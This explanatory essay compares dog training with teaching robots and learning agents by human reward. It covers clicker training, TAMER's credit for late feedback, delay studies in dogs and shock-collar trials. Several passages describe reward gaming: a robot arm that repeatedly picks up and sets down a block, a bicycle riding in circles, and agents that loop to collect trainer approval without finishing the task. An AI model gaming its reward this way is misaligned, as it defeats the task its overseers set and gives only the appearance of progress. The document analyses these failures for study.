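The evidence for both systems is thin. Knox and Stone pointed out in 2009 that neither group had evaluated its dog with an explicit measure of performance. They also thought it unclear whether the methods would work on more complex tasks.

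According to the patent, a number of people tried the method on AIBO, with a separate computer handling speech recognition over a radio link. People with no experience of dog training did not find it natural at first, but they seemed to understand it without difficulty. They treated it as a game and competed to teach the robot rarer and funnier tricks. Many discovered that they could teach a new behaviour sooner by starting from a command they had already taught, such as "dig". The patent doesn't give the number of people, the time they took or how often they failed.

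The trials showed that guiding AIBO can be difficult because the trainer must judge which behaviours are closer to the target without seeing the map that determines closeness. Someone who wants the robot to dig may not think of waving as progress. Kaplan and Oudeyer found that people agreed some transitions felt natural but disagreed about others, especially those based on a behaviour's purpose. They suggested copying transitions from real animals, adding luring, or letting the map adapt to each trainer.

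In their abstract, Kaplan and colleagues claim only that clicker training "can be a promising technique" for pet robots, which is about as much as these observations support. Yoshida and Johnson (2004) report in *Getting back to basics* that AIBO used basic clicker-training software from the Paris laboratory, so Sony evidently thought the technique good enough to sell. But that doesn't show that owners taught their robots faster with two signals than with one. A useful test would have given one group of owners both words and another only "Bravo", then counted how many behaviours AIBO tried before each group got it to dig on command.

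### A robot arm and the withheld treat

Later researchers measured their results more carefully, but they borrowed other parts of dog training. *Good Robot!* (Hundt, Killeen and colleagues, 2019) starts from a lesson in which a dog called Spot learns to ignore a treat. If Spot jumps at the treat, the trainer hides it, so Spot gets nothing but isn't punished. If Spot hesitates, she gets praise and a different treat.

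Hundt and colleagues applied this to a robot arm that had to stack four blocks or line them up in a row. At first, the arm earned reward for every successful grasp and placement. In one run it kept picking up and putting down the same block, and 99% of its grasps succeeded, but it never finished the task. This is much like the bicycle that earned reward for riding in circles. They then gave zero reward for any action that undid earlier progress, such as taking a block off the stack, and reset the scene when this happened.

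In simulation, the best success rate was 13% under the original reward and 94% with the new rule. Further changes, including larger rewards for later stages and a filter that ruled out hopeless actions, raised it to 99%. When Hundt and colleagues transferred the trained programs to a real arm, the best versions completed every stack and row they attempted.

The experiment doesn't quite test positive reinforcement, although the World Economic Forum's *Old dog training methods teach robots new tricks* (2020) presents it as a success for that method. Hundt and colleagues compared zero reward for lost progress with the original scheme, which could reward the arm even while it was undoing its work. They didn't test a penalty, which might have worked just as well. Sensors and the height of the stack determined the reward, so there was no human trainer or anything like a click.

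### A legged robot that learned by luring

Researchers remain interested in dogs as a model for teaching robots. *Towards engaging teaching interfaces for mobile robots* (Preciado Vanegas and Baraka, 2025) draws on how people interact with dogs to build a preliminary system that makes teaching simple navigation enjoyable. *Teaching Robots Like Dogs* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the best documented recent case, uses luring to teach a four-legged robot to respond to speech and gestures.

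Training takes two people. One gives a command, such as "jump over" with a wave above the head, while the other leads the robot with a rod. The robot can already walk and jump, and at this stage it heads for the rod. The system records the words, the gestures, the obstacles and the positions of the robot and the rod.

A robot that only copied these recordings could get lost as soon as it strayed from a recorded route. Yoon and colleagues therefore rebuild each scene in simulation and let the robot make mistakes there. Wherever it ends up, the program uses the direction to the rod's recorded position as the correct answer. During half of the training steps, the simulation also keeps the same command in place until the robot reaches its current goal, so that a robot that is still slow early in training can finish one command before it gets the next.

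With less than an hour of recordings, the robot learned six tasks, including following a person, zigzagging between tyres and jumping over a box. Yoon and colleagues measured an average success rate of 97.15% in the rebuilt simulations. For the simplest tasks, success meant finishing within a metre of the right place. The real robot also completed an obstacle course five times in a row.

The system had more trouble with new people, because they gestured differently. A few minutes of extra recordings, 4.5 on average, largely solved this:

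| | Success before extra recordings | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First new user | 74.0% | 95.3% |
| Second new user | 80.8% | 91.5% |
| Third new user | 64.3% | 98.7% |

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the robot needed both speech and gestures. It succeeded about 90% of the time with both, but only about 20% with either alone. The robot can't tell where to go from "go there" unless it sees where the person is pointing. "Jump over" was an exception, with 67% success from speech alone, because the robot could find the box without help.

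This is much stronger evidence than either of the earlier dogs provided. The system isn't ready for home use, though, because the person has to wear a motion-capture suit and someone has to measure the obstacles beforehand.

Luring worked better here than Kaplan and Oudeyer's table suggests, mainly because the robot could already jump and only had to learn where to go. A dog follows a treat because it wants to eat it, and the trainer still has to reward the dog and gradually remove the lure. Yoon's robot needs neither a click nor a reward, because its program steers it towards the rod and the rod's recorded position gives it the correct answer at every moment. But someone has to be able to show the robot where to go. A trainer who can recognise a good performance but can't demonstrate one still has to teach by approval and disapproval.

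## Late feedback and how TAMER assigns it to an action

A trainer who teaches by approval needs time to see an act, judge it and press a button or say a word, and the learner keeps acting in the meantime. A puppy may be halfway out of its sit when the click sounds, and a simulated car that chooses a new action every 150 milliseconds may have chosen three or four more. Animal trainers practise until they are quick. Knox and Stone instead designed TAMER to allow for the delay and estimate which action the trainer meant.

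### How late the feedback comes

North Carolina State University's *New Tech Uses Hardware, Software to Train Dogs More Efficiently* (2016) describes researchers comparing an expert dog trainer with a machine. The dog wore a harness whose sensors tracked its posture, and when it went from standing to sitting, a computer beeped and released a treat. The program often rewarded the wrong posture if it responded at once, but waiting until the sensor data left no doubt that the dog had sat made the treat too late to be useful.

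The team worked with 16 volunteers and their dogs to find the best compromise, then tested it against the expert trainer. The trainer rewarded the right posture 100% of the time and the program 96%. Their average response times were about the same, but the program's hardly varied, while the trainer's varied a lot.

Ordinary owners are less reliable. For *The Effects of Delayed Positive Reinforcement on Learning in Dogs*, Browne (2015) filmed 15 people in beginners' classes at three New Zealand dog clubs and timed them frame by frame. They usually praised the dog before feeding it. Praise came an average of 0.62 seconds after the dog sat or lay down, though the slowest owner averaged 1.67 seconds. Food came an average of 0.98 seconds after that, usually counted from the praise. *Timing of reinforcement during dog training* (Browne, Starkey and colleagues, 2011), an early report on seven of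 the owners, found that the first reward could come at once or more than five seconds late.

The owners gave neither praise nor food after 553 of the dogs' 958 correct responses. Browne suspects that these owners may be better trainers than most, because they had paid for lessons and volunteered to be filmed.

In the early data, owners who were slower to reward tended to have dogs that made more mistakes, but seven owners were too few to rule out chance. Among all 15 owners, those whose dogs obeyed more often were slower to praise. Browne suggests that people may expect an experienced dog to hold its position for longer before they reward it. Finding out how late feedback affects learning required an experiment that controlled the delay.

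### What one second costs a dog

Browne did this with 60 pet dogs, 20 in each of the three groups. Each dog was loose in a pen with two boxes that smelled of food. When it put its head into the correct box, it broke an infrared beam, which triggered a beep and a piece of food from an automatic feeder. The researcher sat behind a screen so the dog could not pick up hints from a person.

| Beep | Food | Dogs that learned | Average time to learn, where measured |
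|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Immediate | 12 | 9 min 18 s |
| 1 second late | 1 second late | 5 | 24 min 38 s |
| Immediate | 1 second late | 8 | 29 min 52 s |

The difference in how many dogs learned was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.079). Learning times did differ significantly across the three groups, but they exclude the dogs that never learned. Browne then tried immediate food with the 27 dogs that had failed with a delay. Thirteen of them learned, typically in less than six minutes. Their earlier time in the pen may have helped, but how quickly they learned suggests that the delay had been holding them back.

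Longer delays also hindered learning in three experiments by Lord (2011), in which dogs had to touch a wand with their noses. When food came two seconds late, the dogs learned more slowly and sometimes not at all.

One second seems short beside the delays of about 30 seconds with which rats and pigeons can learn to operate a lever or key, but those animals were much hungrier than the dogs and had many more sessions. Browne also noticed that after one second the dogs had already taken their heads out of the box, so the food arrived while they were doing something else. Similarly, one owner in the classes kept rewarding a dog for the wrong position because it moved from sitting to lying down before the reward came.

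An immediate beep had only a small benefit, which could have been due to chance, even though the signal had helped Grice's rats. Browne thinks some dogs may have paid more attention to the noise of the feeder, which came with the food. The sample was also unusual in that 51 of the 111 dogs recruited had to leave the study, mostly because they were distressed or did not care about the food.

Dogs still learn from their owners despite the harm done by short delays, perhaps because owners unknowingly mark the behaviour before they give deliberate feedback. Browne filmed another 21 owners as they taught simple tasks, such as stepping onto a mat. In about three quarters of trials, the owner made a visible movement, such as reaching for the food, before giving any deliberate feedback. This movement came 0.31 seconds after the dog's response on average, half the delay of the praise in the classes.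 Browne did not test whether the dogs used these movements, but similar signals may have helped the puppies trained with food alone.

### Practising the click

Feng, Howell and Bennett (2017), in *Comparing trainers’ reports of clicker use to the use of clickers*, analysed interviews with 13 dog trainers, along with seven books and five websites. These sources generally agreed that trainers should click at the exact moment the dog does what they want. One book told readers not to worry about what the dog is doing when the food arrives, while another told them to withhold the food if the dog leaves its position after the click.

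Many of the sources also described clicker training as frustrating to learn. One trainer complained of holding a lead in one hand and managing treats while the dog pulled in every direction. People who find the clicker awkward often say "yes" or "good" instead, because they always have their voice with them.

*Remember when?*, an article for clicker trainers, compares the skill to typing, which feels clumsy at first and improves with daily practice. Its list of skills includes keeping the hands and body still while watching the animal. Browne's results suggest that this is useful because the dog may respond to the trainer's hand instead of the click if the hand moves first.

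Trainers can practise their timing without a dog, for instance by dropping a ball and clicking each time it hits the floor. The exercise gets harder as the bounces become shorter and faster. It probably teaches anticipation as well as speed, since someone who waits to see each bounce will always click late. Similarly, a trainer who knows how a dog begins to sit can start to press the clicker before its rear touches the ground.

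### A program that models its trainer

Knox and Stone (2008) designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) to let people without technical training teach a program by watching it and reacting. In their later experiments, the trainer pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove, and the program treated each press as a positive or negative number. They called this number "reward" in 2008 and "reinforcement" in 2009.

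The program learns to predict this human reward. It describes the current state and each possible action by a list of numbers called features, written f₁, f₂ and so on, and gives each feature a weight w. Its prediction is the weighted sum

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

At each step, the program calculates the prediction for every available action and takes the action with the highest. If the trainer then sends a signal h, it corrects each weight by

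change in wᵢ = α × (h − Ĥ(s, a)) × fᵢ

where α (alpha) sets the size of the correction. This is supervised learning, with the trainer's signals as the right answers.

Suppose a person is training the nine-square robot described earlier, and the program keeps a separate weight for each action in each square. On the centre square, it predicts a reward of 0.5 for moving left and 0.2 for moving up, so the robot moves left. The trainer disapproves, which counts as −1. The prediction for moving left was 1.5 too high, so if α is 0.5, it falls by 0.75 to −0.25. The next time the robot reaches the centre square, it will move up.

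The trainer's disapproval made the program try something new. Knox and Stone found that this was enough exploration for their tasks, so the program did not need to take random actions. It would need another way to explore if there were useful actions the trainer didn't know about.

TAMER looks no further ahead than the next human reward, so its discount factor is 0. This can work because the trainer knows where the charger is and approves of a step that leads towards it, so the judgement already takes the future into account. (The short horizon also suits trainers who give a lot of praise.)

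Since TAMER ignores the charger's own reward, the trainer could even teach the robot to wait in the bottom left corner instead.

When the trainer is silent, the program makes no correction and keeps acting on what it has learned, whereas a dog that stopped getting food would gradually stop performing the trained behavior. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer might be distracted, or might have stopped because the program was already doing well. They also expected trainers to raise their standards over time, so they chose a learning method that could keep adjusting to new feedback.

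In 2008 Knox and Stone gave "clicker training" as another name for teaching by human reward. Their 2009 paper limited the term to training in which the person can give only positive signals. Even then the comparison is loose, because TAMER uses each signal directly as a number, and the trainer never has to pair it with food or anything else.

### Dividing one signal among several actions

The first version of TAMER assumed that the trainer had time to respond to each action before the next one finished, and it applied each signal to the last completed action. By the time a signal arrived, the program had already chosen its next action, so it could repeat a mistake once before the correction took effect.

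When a program acts several times a second, a trainer's signal can't be matched with certainty to one action. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was responding to just one recent action, and divided the credit among all the candidates. Each action's share is the probability that it was the one the trainer meant.

To calculate this, the designer chooses a probability distribution f(x) for the trainer's delay, where x is the delay in seconds. If a step began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its credit is the area under the curve between those two times:

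cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

The credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone gave no probability to delays under 0.2 seconds, because studies of human response times suggested that people cannot react faster than that.

They tested the rule on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car starts between two steep hills. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to go back and forth to gain momentum. The program chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. That range is 0.4 seconds wide, so f(x) is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 inside it and 0 outside. If the signal arrives just as a step ends, the credits are:

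| Step | Time before the signal | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 s range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0–0.15 s | None | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The latest action gets no credit, because the trainer could not have reacted to it yet. If the signal arrives halfway through a step, the range overlaps four earlier steps, which get credits of 0.0625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.1875, from most recent to oldest.

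The program multiplies each step's features by that step's credit and adds the results. It then predicts the reward from this sum and corrects the weights as before. Suppose all predictions start at 0, each action has its own weight, and the trainer sends a signal of 1. With α at 0.5, the predictions for the four steps in the table rise by 0, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.1875.

At least two of those actions have gained credit they didn't earn. This should matter less over many signals, because the action the trainer likes will be in the range each time, while the actions around it will vary. But if the same few actions always occur together, the program can't determine which one earned the approval.

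The result also depends on whether the assumed delays are right. The dog owners in Browne's study took 0.62 seconds on average to praise their dogs, just outside the range used for Mountain Car. If a TAMER trainer were that slow, the program would give credit only to actions that came after the right one. People can probably press a key faster than praise a dog, but Knox and Stone don't report measuring their trainers' delays.

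### Results in Tetris and Mountain Car

In their first experiment, Knox and Stone recruited nine people to teach the program Tetris, a game in which the player arranges falling blocks to complete and clear horizontal lines. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. The program chose each block's final position from a list instead of steering the block as a human player would. It made these choices less often than once a second, so the trainers could respond to individual actions and the program did not need to divide the credit among several actions.

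The trainers practised on two agents before training the one that counted. By the third game, that agent cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results from programs that learned without a person:

| Method | Lines in game 3 | Best result | Games needed for the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
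| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned much faster at first, but the best of the slower methods eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Human training is therefore attractive when practice is expensive, as with a robot that can break, but less so for a computer game that a program can play thousands of times.

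Training longer might not have helped much. The amount of feedback rose until the third game and then fell sharply, and most people had stopped training by the end of the fifth because they thought they could not improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning method was limiting the agent. Other programs had reached far higher scores with the same kind of weighted sum, but they used it to choose moves directly, without predicting a reward. A simple sum may be enough to rank moves in Tetris but too crude to predict what a person will think of them.

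Mountain Car was a better test of the credit rule because the car acted too often for anyone to judge each action separately. Nineteen people trained agents for three runs of 20 attempts each, and the first run was practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning method that received −1 for every step until the car reached the top. They tuned one version of Sarsa(λ) to do well over the first three attempts and another over all 20.

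On average, the human-trained agents beat the first version throughout. They beat the second for about five attempts and roughly matched it after that. Agents trained by the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

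These results show that people could teach a fast-moving agent with late signals. Knox and Stone did not test the same agent without the credit rule, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed. To find out, they could have given all the credit to the latest action for some trainers and divided it among recent actions for others.

### Slower agents and larger networks

A designer can also slow the agent down so that the trainer has time to respond. Knox and Stone considered this in 2009, but pointed out that slowing the agent can change the task and may be impossible for a physical machine such as a helicopter.

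In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) had a virtual agent act more slowly when it was uncertain what the trainer wanted, which encouraged people to give more explicit feedback at those points. In a study with 60 participants, this agent did better than fixed-speed agents on several measures. The slower pace also gives the trainer a hint about where the agent needs help, much as a dog's hesitation does.

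*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the original method's weighted sum with a deep neural network, which could learn from images of the screen without a hand-made list of features. It also stored past feedback so that the program could learn from each signal many times. After 15 minutes of human feedback, the agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people did.

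The 2009 version of TAMER uses the delay distribution to mix the recent actions together, then compares a single prediction with the trainer's signal. Deep TAMER compares the signal with the prediction for each action separately, and gives more weight to actions with more credit. With the Mountain Car figures and a signal of 1, it would push the predictions for all three credited actions towards 1, the third and fourth latest more strongly than the second latest.

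In *GUIDE* (2024), Zhang, Ji and colleagues let trainers give a continuous rating instead of occasional key presses. The system adds this rating to the task's own reward, so it also does reward shaping in the narrower sense. A second network learns to imitate the trainer's ratings and can take over when the trainer stops. In a study with 50 people, ten minutes of feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with reinforcement learning alone.

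A continuous rating gives the program far more data, but people don't use a scale consistently over time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) therefore converts the ratings into comparisons between behaviour at nearby moments, and discards comparisons where the ratings are too close to show a clear preference. If a trainer becomes stricter over ten minutes, the ratings will drift, but ratings of two moments a few seconds apart should still be comparable. This method addresses changes in the trainer's standard more than delays in the feedback.

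### Practised timing and modelled delay

A program can correct for a long delay if the delay is always the same. If a Mountain Car trainer always responded exactly half a second late, the designer could give all the credit to the fourth most recent step, and the signal would be as precise as an immediate one. A dog has no such correction, and a one-second delay seems to have stopped many of Browne's dogs from learning.

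Variation in the trainer's delay is the bigger problem for the program. If the delay could be anything from 0.2 to 5 seconds, with every value equally likely, each step of 0.15 seconds would get at most 0.15 ÷ 4.8, or about 3%, of the credit, and the program would need many more signals to learn which action the trainer liked. The expert in the NC State study was as fast as the computer on average but much less consistent, and that inconsistency would make TAMER spread the credit over more steps.

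Practice would therefore help TAMER's trainers too, if it made their delays more regular. An engineer has fewer ways to help a dog, because nobody can change how a dog connects a reward with its earlier behaviour. The best option is to have a sensor do the slow part of the trainer's job, as the harness did, but then someone has to define the right posture well enough for the sensor to detect it.

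Even with a good delay model, a trainer can't single out one action in a fast task. A clicker trainer with good timing can mark the instant a dog turns its head. In Mountain Car, however, every signal covers at least three actions, and the program can identify which one prompted it only when those actions recur alongside different ones.

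## Reward-heavy feedback in animals and in machines

Even a trainer with perfect timing has to decide how much to reward good acts and punish bad ones. Clicker trainers mostly reward, and many people call this "positive training". The name covers three separate claims: that rewards teach as well as punishments do, that punishments harm the learner, and that people would rather reward than punish. Studies of dogs mainly address the first two. For machines, the third has turned out to matter most, because a program can sometimes earn more reward from a generous trainer by never finishing its task.

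### Electronic collars and rewards

Much of the evidence on dogs concerns the electronic collar, which gives a short electric shock to the neck when the handler presses a button. Its supporters recommend it mainly for dogs that chase livestock or don't come when called, because a trainer can't give a treat from across a field.

For *The Welfare Consequences and Efficacy of Training Pet Dogs* (2014), Cooper, Cracknell and colleagues recruited 63 dogs with such problems and split them into three groups of 21. Two trainers chosen by the collar manufacturers' association taught one group with shock collars and another without. Two trainers from an association that rejects the collars taught the third. The dogs had two 15-minute sessions a day for four or five days. Dogs in the collar group also got food, play or praise when they obeyed, so the study compared training that combined shocks and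 rewards with training that left out the shocks.

| | Collar and rewards | Same trainers, no collar | Reward-based trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who saw the problem improve | 19 of 21 | 18 of 19 | 19 of 21 |
| Owners confident of carrying on with the method | 16 of 21 | 18 of 19 | 21 of 21 |

The collar brought no visible gain. But about nine in ten owners reported an improvement whatever the method, so a better method would have been hard to detect.

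China, Mills and Cooper (2020), in *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, measured how the same 63 dogs responded to "come" and "sit". Johnson and Wynne (2024) report in *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods* that the dogs with reward-based trainers responded faster and needed fewer commands. They also summarise a critique of the project. The reward-based trainers worked at a different place and time of year, nobody measured the dogs' behaviour before training, and the dogs were already obedient in the first sessions. The critics also thought the shocks were too weak for a fair test of the collar. Cooper, Mills and China (2021), in *Response*, defended their methods and pointed out that they had made no specific recommendations about the law.

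The fairest comparison is between the first two groups, which had the same trainers at the same farm. It suggests that a collar adds little when a good trainer teaches a dog to come back. It doesn't show that rewards alone are enough, because the trainers in the second group could also use pressure on the leash.

A survey by Blackwell, Bolster and colleagues (2012), *The use of electronic collars for training domestic dogs*, also supports using rewards. Owners who had used rewards for recall or chasing problems reported success more often than owners who had used other methods. The researchers note that these owners may have been better trainers or had easier dogs.

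### A randomised trial with dogs that chase

Johnson and Wynne's own experiment gave a very different result. They recruited 30 dogs and kept the 19 that consistently chased a piece of plastic pulled along by a motor. They assigned these dogs at random to three groups, all with the same two trainers. Two dogs in the collar group left the study because they had received more than the permitted 20 shocks, so six dogs remained in that group and eleven in the other two combined.

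In the collar group, the trainer said "banana" and gave a shock when the dog reached the lure. All six dogs stopped running at the lure within one or two sessions. The other eleven dogs first spent one session hearing "banana" just before a treat dropped into a bowl. Then the trainer said the word and dropped a treat whenever a dog crossed a line on its way to the lure. The lure ran at full speed from the start for five of these dogs. For the other six, it stayed still at first and was supposed to speed up only as the dog improved.

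On the last day the trainers gave neither shocks nor food. All six collar dogs left the lure alone in three tests in the training arena, and four did so in a fourth test with a new lure in a new place. (According to the paper's abstract, 67% of them chased it in the fourth test, but the detailed results describe four successes.) None of the eleven food-trained dogs passed any test. The sample was small, but luck is not a plausible explanation, because if the training had made no difference, the chance of all six successes in the arena falling in the collar group would have been 1 in 12,376.

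The trial may not have given food a fair chance. When the trainer said "banana", the dog was 17 metres from the lure and 23 metres from the bowl. These dogs also find chasing itself rewarding, and the trainers could not withhold that reward because the lure kept running.

The attempt at shaping also went wrong. The plan was to speed up the lure once a dog had turned back four times out of five, and three of the six dogs learned to respond while the lure was stationary. But the trainers skipped the lowest speed because dogs caught and destroyed the lure, and for some dogs they had to go straight to the highest. Three dogs that never met the standard still faced a moving lure in the last sessions. Trainers' rules for shaping are meant to prevent this kind of jump.

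*What evidence can validate a dog training method?* (Bastos, Warren and Krupenye, 2024) questions whether the training protocols were suitable. Johnson and Wynne accept that a slower programme might have worked, and that they never checked whether the dogs would have preferred a toy to food. They gave each method the same few days because supporters of the collar cite speed as one of its advantages. Even so, the collar dogs had one more session with the lure than the others.

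*Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods* (DeLeeuw and Williams, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, this was the only published randomised trial to compare the two approaches. Together with the earlier studies, the trial suggests that whether shocks have an advantage over food depends on the task. Shocks have shown no advantage in teaching a dog to come when called, but they can stop a dog from chasing within a day or two, which a short food programme fails to do. A longer food programme might also succeed, but nobody has run that trial.

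### Stress during and after training

Before their main study, Cooper and colleagues filmed trainers using the shock collar in their usual way on nine dogs. Eight had been brought in for chasing sheep, and most of these got shocks at the highest setting with no warning. The dogs were tense for 10% of the time before the first shock and 50% afterwards. They yelped 13 times after shocks and not once before. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose in their saliva, although the excitement of meeting sheep may have contributed.

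In the main study, the trainers adjusted the shock to each dog and could use a vibration as a warning, and the signs of stress were milder. Dogs in the collar group were tense more often and yawned more than those with reward-based trainers. But they were not reliably tenser than a second group that had the same trainers and no collar, so the trainers or the place may explain part of the difference. Cortisol did not rise over the sessions in any group, and the dogs with reward-based trainers had higher levels than the second group even before training, so the cortisol measurements did not settle the question.

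Studies of ordinary training point more clearly towards harm. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* describes a 2020 study in which Vieira de Castro and colleagues compared 92 dogs, classifying their training from videos of classes. Forty-two had reward-based training, 28 had training based on unpleasant methods, and 22 had a mixture. The dogs trained with unpleasant methods showed more signs of stress in class and had higher cortisol afterwards. They also behaved more pessimistically in the test described in the section on clickers, where a bowl is put in an ambiguous place. The mixed group's results fell in between. Casey and colleagues compared 50 matched pairs of dogs and found that those whose owners used two or more unpleasant methods were slower to approach the ambiguous bowl.

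Neither study assigned the training at random, so owners who chose punishment may have had more difficult dogs or treated them differently at home. Punishment still probably does some harm, because the results consistently point in the same direction. Food training can have a similar effect if some clicks go unrewarded, as in Cimarelli's trial.

In Johnson and Wynne's trial, all the dogs trained with shock collars yelped when shocked. The researchers saw few other signs of stress and concluded that the side effects could be minimal under strict protocols. Bastos and colleagues dispute this conclusion. The evidence for it is weak, because the dogs moved too fast for the cameras to pick up subtle signs of stress and only nine of the 19 gave a cortisol sample every day. The main results also left out the two dogs that received the most shocks. In Ambrook's *To Shock or Not to Shock*, Johnson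 herself says there isn't enough data on how collars affect dogs emotionally.

The harm probably depends on how well the dog can predict the shock. Johnson and Wynne describe an experiment by Schalke and colleagues in which cortisol rose least in laboratory beagles shocked for moving towards a prey-like object, and most in those shocked at arbitrary moments. An ordinary owner's slow reactions may therefore be more serious with a shock collar than with treats. A late treat or shock may teach the dog very little, but the shock also hurts it for no reason it can detect.

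The Scottish Animal Welfare Commission's *Dog training* report repeats the commission's 2023 conclusion that hand-held electronic collars are an unjustifiable threat to welfare. It also acknowledges gaps in the evidence on which methods work better. These positions are compatible because a method can be effective and still do too much harm to be acceptable.

### How much people approve and disapprove

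Professional dog trainers mostly say they prefer rewards. DeLeeuw and Williams interviewed 35 American trainers, 17 who relied on rewards and 18 who also used unpleasant methods. Both groups said they used positive reinforcement most, although the second group rated punishment as equally effective. Owners' methods vary more. The Scottish Animal Welfare Commission cites a survey in which 20% of British respondents used devices that work through discomfort, and Johnson and Wynne cite one in which 26% of French dog owners used electronic collars.

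People who train computer programs lean more consistently towards reward. In Thomaz and Breazeal's simulated kitchen, 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Over the whole experiment, 69.8% of signals were positive. Knox and Stone found the same bias in records from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car. In total, 45 of them each gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts.

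Eight Tetris trainers approved more than they disapproved even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game, so good performance doesn't explain the bias towards reward. The reason is unknown, but people may dislike scolding, or may think that silence is criticism enough. Asking trainers to pick the better of two behaviours would remove the bias, because they couldn't favour both, but these trainers judged one behaviour at a time.

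### How a loop can be worth more than the goal

Extra approval does little harm to TAMER, which uses only the next signal. If every action gets one extra point, the same action still scores highest. Extra approval becomes a problem when an agent also counts future approval and the task ends at a goal.

Suppose an agent can walk in a circle that earns an average of 0.5 per step, because some of its steps happen to go in the right direction. It can repeat the circle forever, so with a discount factor of γ the circle is worth

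0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 ÷ (1 − γ)

Suppose also that the direct route has five steps that earn 1 each, followed by a step into the goal that earns 10. Its value is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + 10γ⁵

| Discount factor | Circling forever | Going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 14.4 |
| 1 | No limit | 15 |

An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 goes to the goal, but at 0.99 it does better by circling. The switch happens at about 0.96.

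The trainer has made no obvious mistake. Each step of the direct route earns twice as much as an average step of the circle, and the goal earns twenty times as much. But reaching the goal also ends the approval. At γ = 0.99, the goal would have to earn more than 47 to make finishing worthwhile. If each press of the approval key counts as 1, the trainer would need to press it 48 times. At γ = 1, no number of presses would be enough.

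Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the positive circuits problem. (A loop earning 0.5 per step is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99, as they say, but their formula mistakenly gives the sum as 100.) The bicycle that rode in circles had the same problem because of a reward its designers had written, whereas here an ordinary human habit is enough to cause it.

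Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the problem without identifying it. Knox and Stone noticed that projects with human trainers typically set γ between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas researchers who write the reward themselves seldom go below 0.9. One project with a human trainer used 0.99, but its steps lasted only five thousandths of a second. A reward one second (200 steps) away therefore counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its full value.

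### What happened when agents looked further ahead

To test the idea, Knox and Stone used the signals recorded from the 19 people who had trained the Mountain Car agents. They built a fixed model for each person that predicted how that person would reward any action. A learning program then practised for 4,000 attempts with each model's predictions as its reward, at each of 15 discount factors. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

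At γ = 1, the car did as badly as possible with all 19 models, using all 400 steps on every attempt by the end of training. At γ = 0.99, it did so with 18 of them. Yet with every model, the car collected more predicted approval per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and each repeated roughly the same circuit. The agents had often performed well at first, then quickly got worse.

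The original trainers had been teaching an agent that looked only at the next signal, and they might have given different signals to one that looked further ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained such agents live. Forty-two people recruited online taught a simulated robot to reach water on a grid of 30 squares, by a route that took at least 19 steps. Each person trained an agent with one of five discount factors. The session stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

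The agent used TAMER to predict the trainer's reward Ĥ(s, a) for each action a in each square s, then planned ahead with those predictions. It repeatedly updated the value of every square by the rule

V(s) = the highest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s') among the available actions

where s' is the square to which the action leads. It ran through the whole grid about 40 times during each step, so it could respond almost immediately when the trainer's signals changed its predictions.

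Success fell steadily as the discount factor, γ, rose. The difference from γ = 0 was statistically significant at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and much more so at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than all the others. After training, 35 of the 42 predicted reward functions contained at least one loop whose rewards added up to a positive total. Half of the people who had given mostly negative reward had created such a loop.

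The trainers seemed to adapt their feedback to γ. At γ = 0 all ten gave mostly positive reward, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave mostly negative reward. One person, whose agent had γ at 0.9, complained that the reward key had little effect and only the punishment key worked. The small groups may explain some of the shift at high γ, but a far-sighted agent apparently leads people to punish it more. Because such an agent can collect rewards without finishing the task, its trainer could easily conclude, wrongly, that rewards don't teach.

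### Short horizons and tasks that carry on

The simplest remedy is to keep γ low, as TAMER does. The agent then has no reason to go in circles to earn later approval, but the trainer has to judge each step. The agent learns what to do in each square without learning the goal.

Another option is to make every reward negative, so that the agent hurries to finish. This works only if every ending is a good one. If the grid also contains a pit, an agent that can expect only punishment does best to head for the nearer ending, even if that is the pit.

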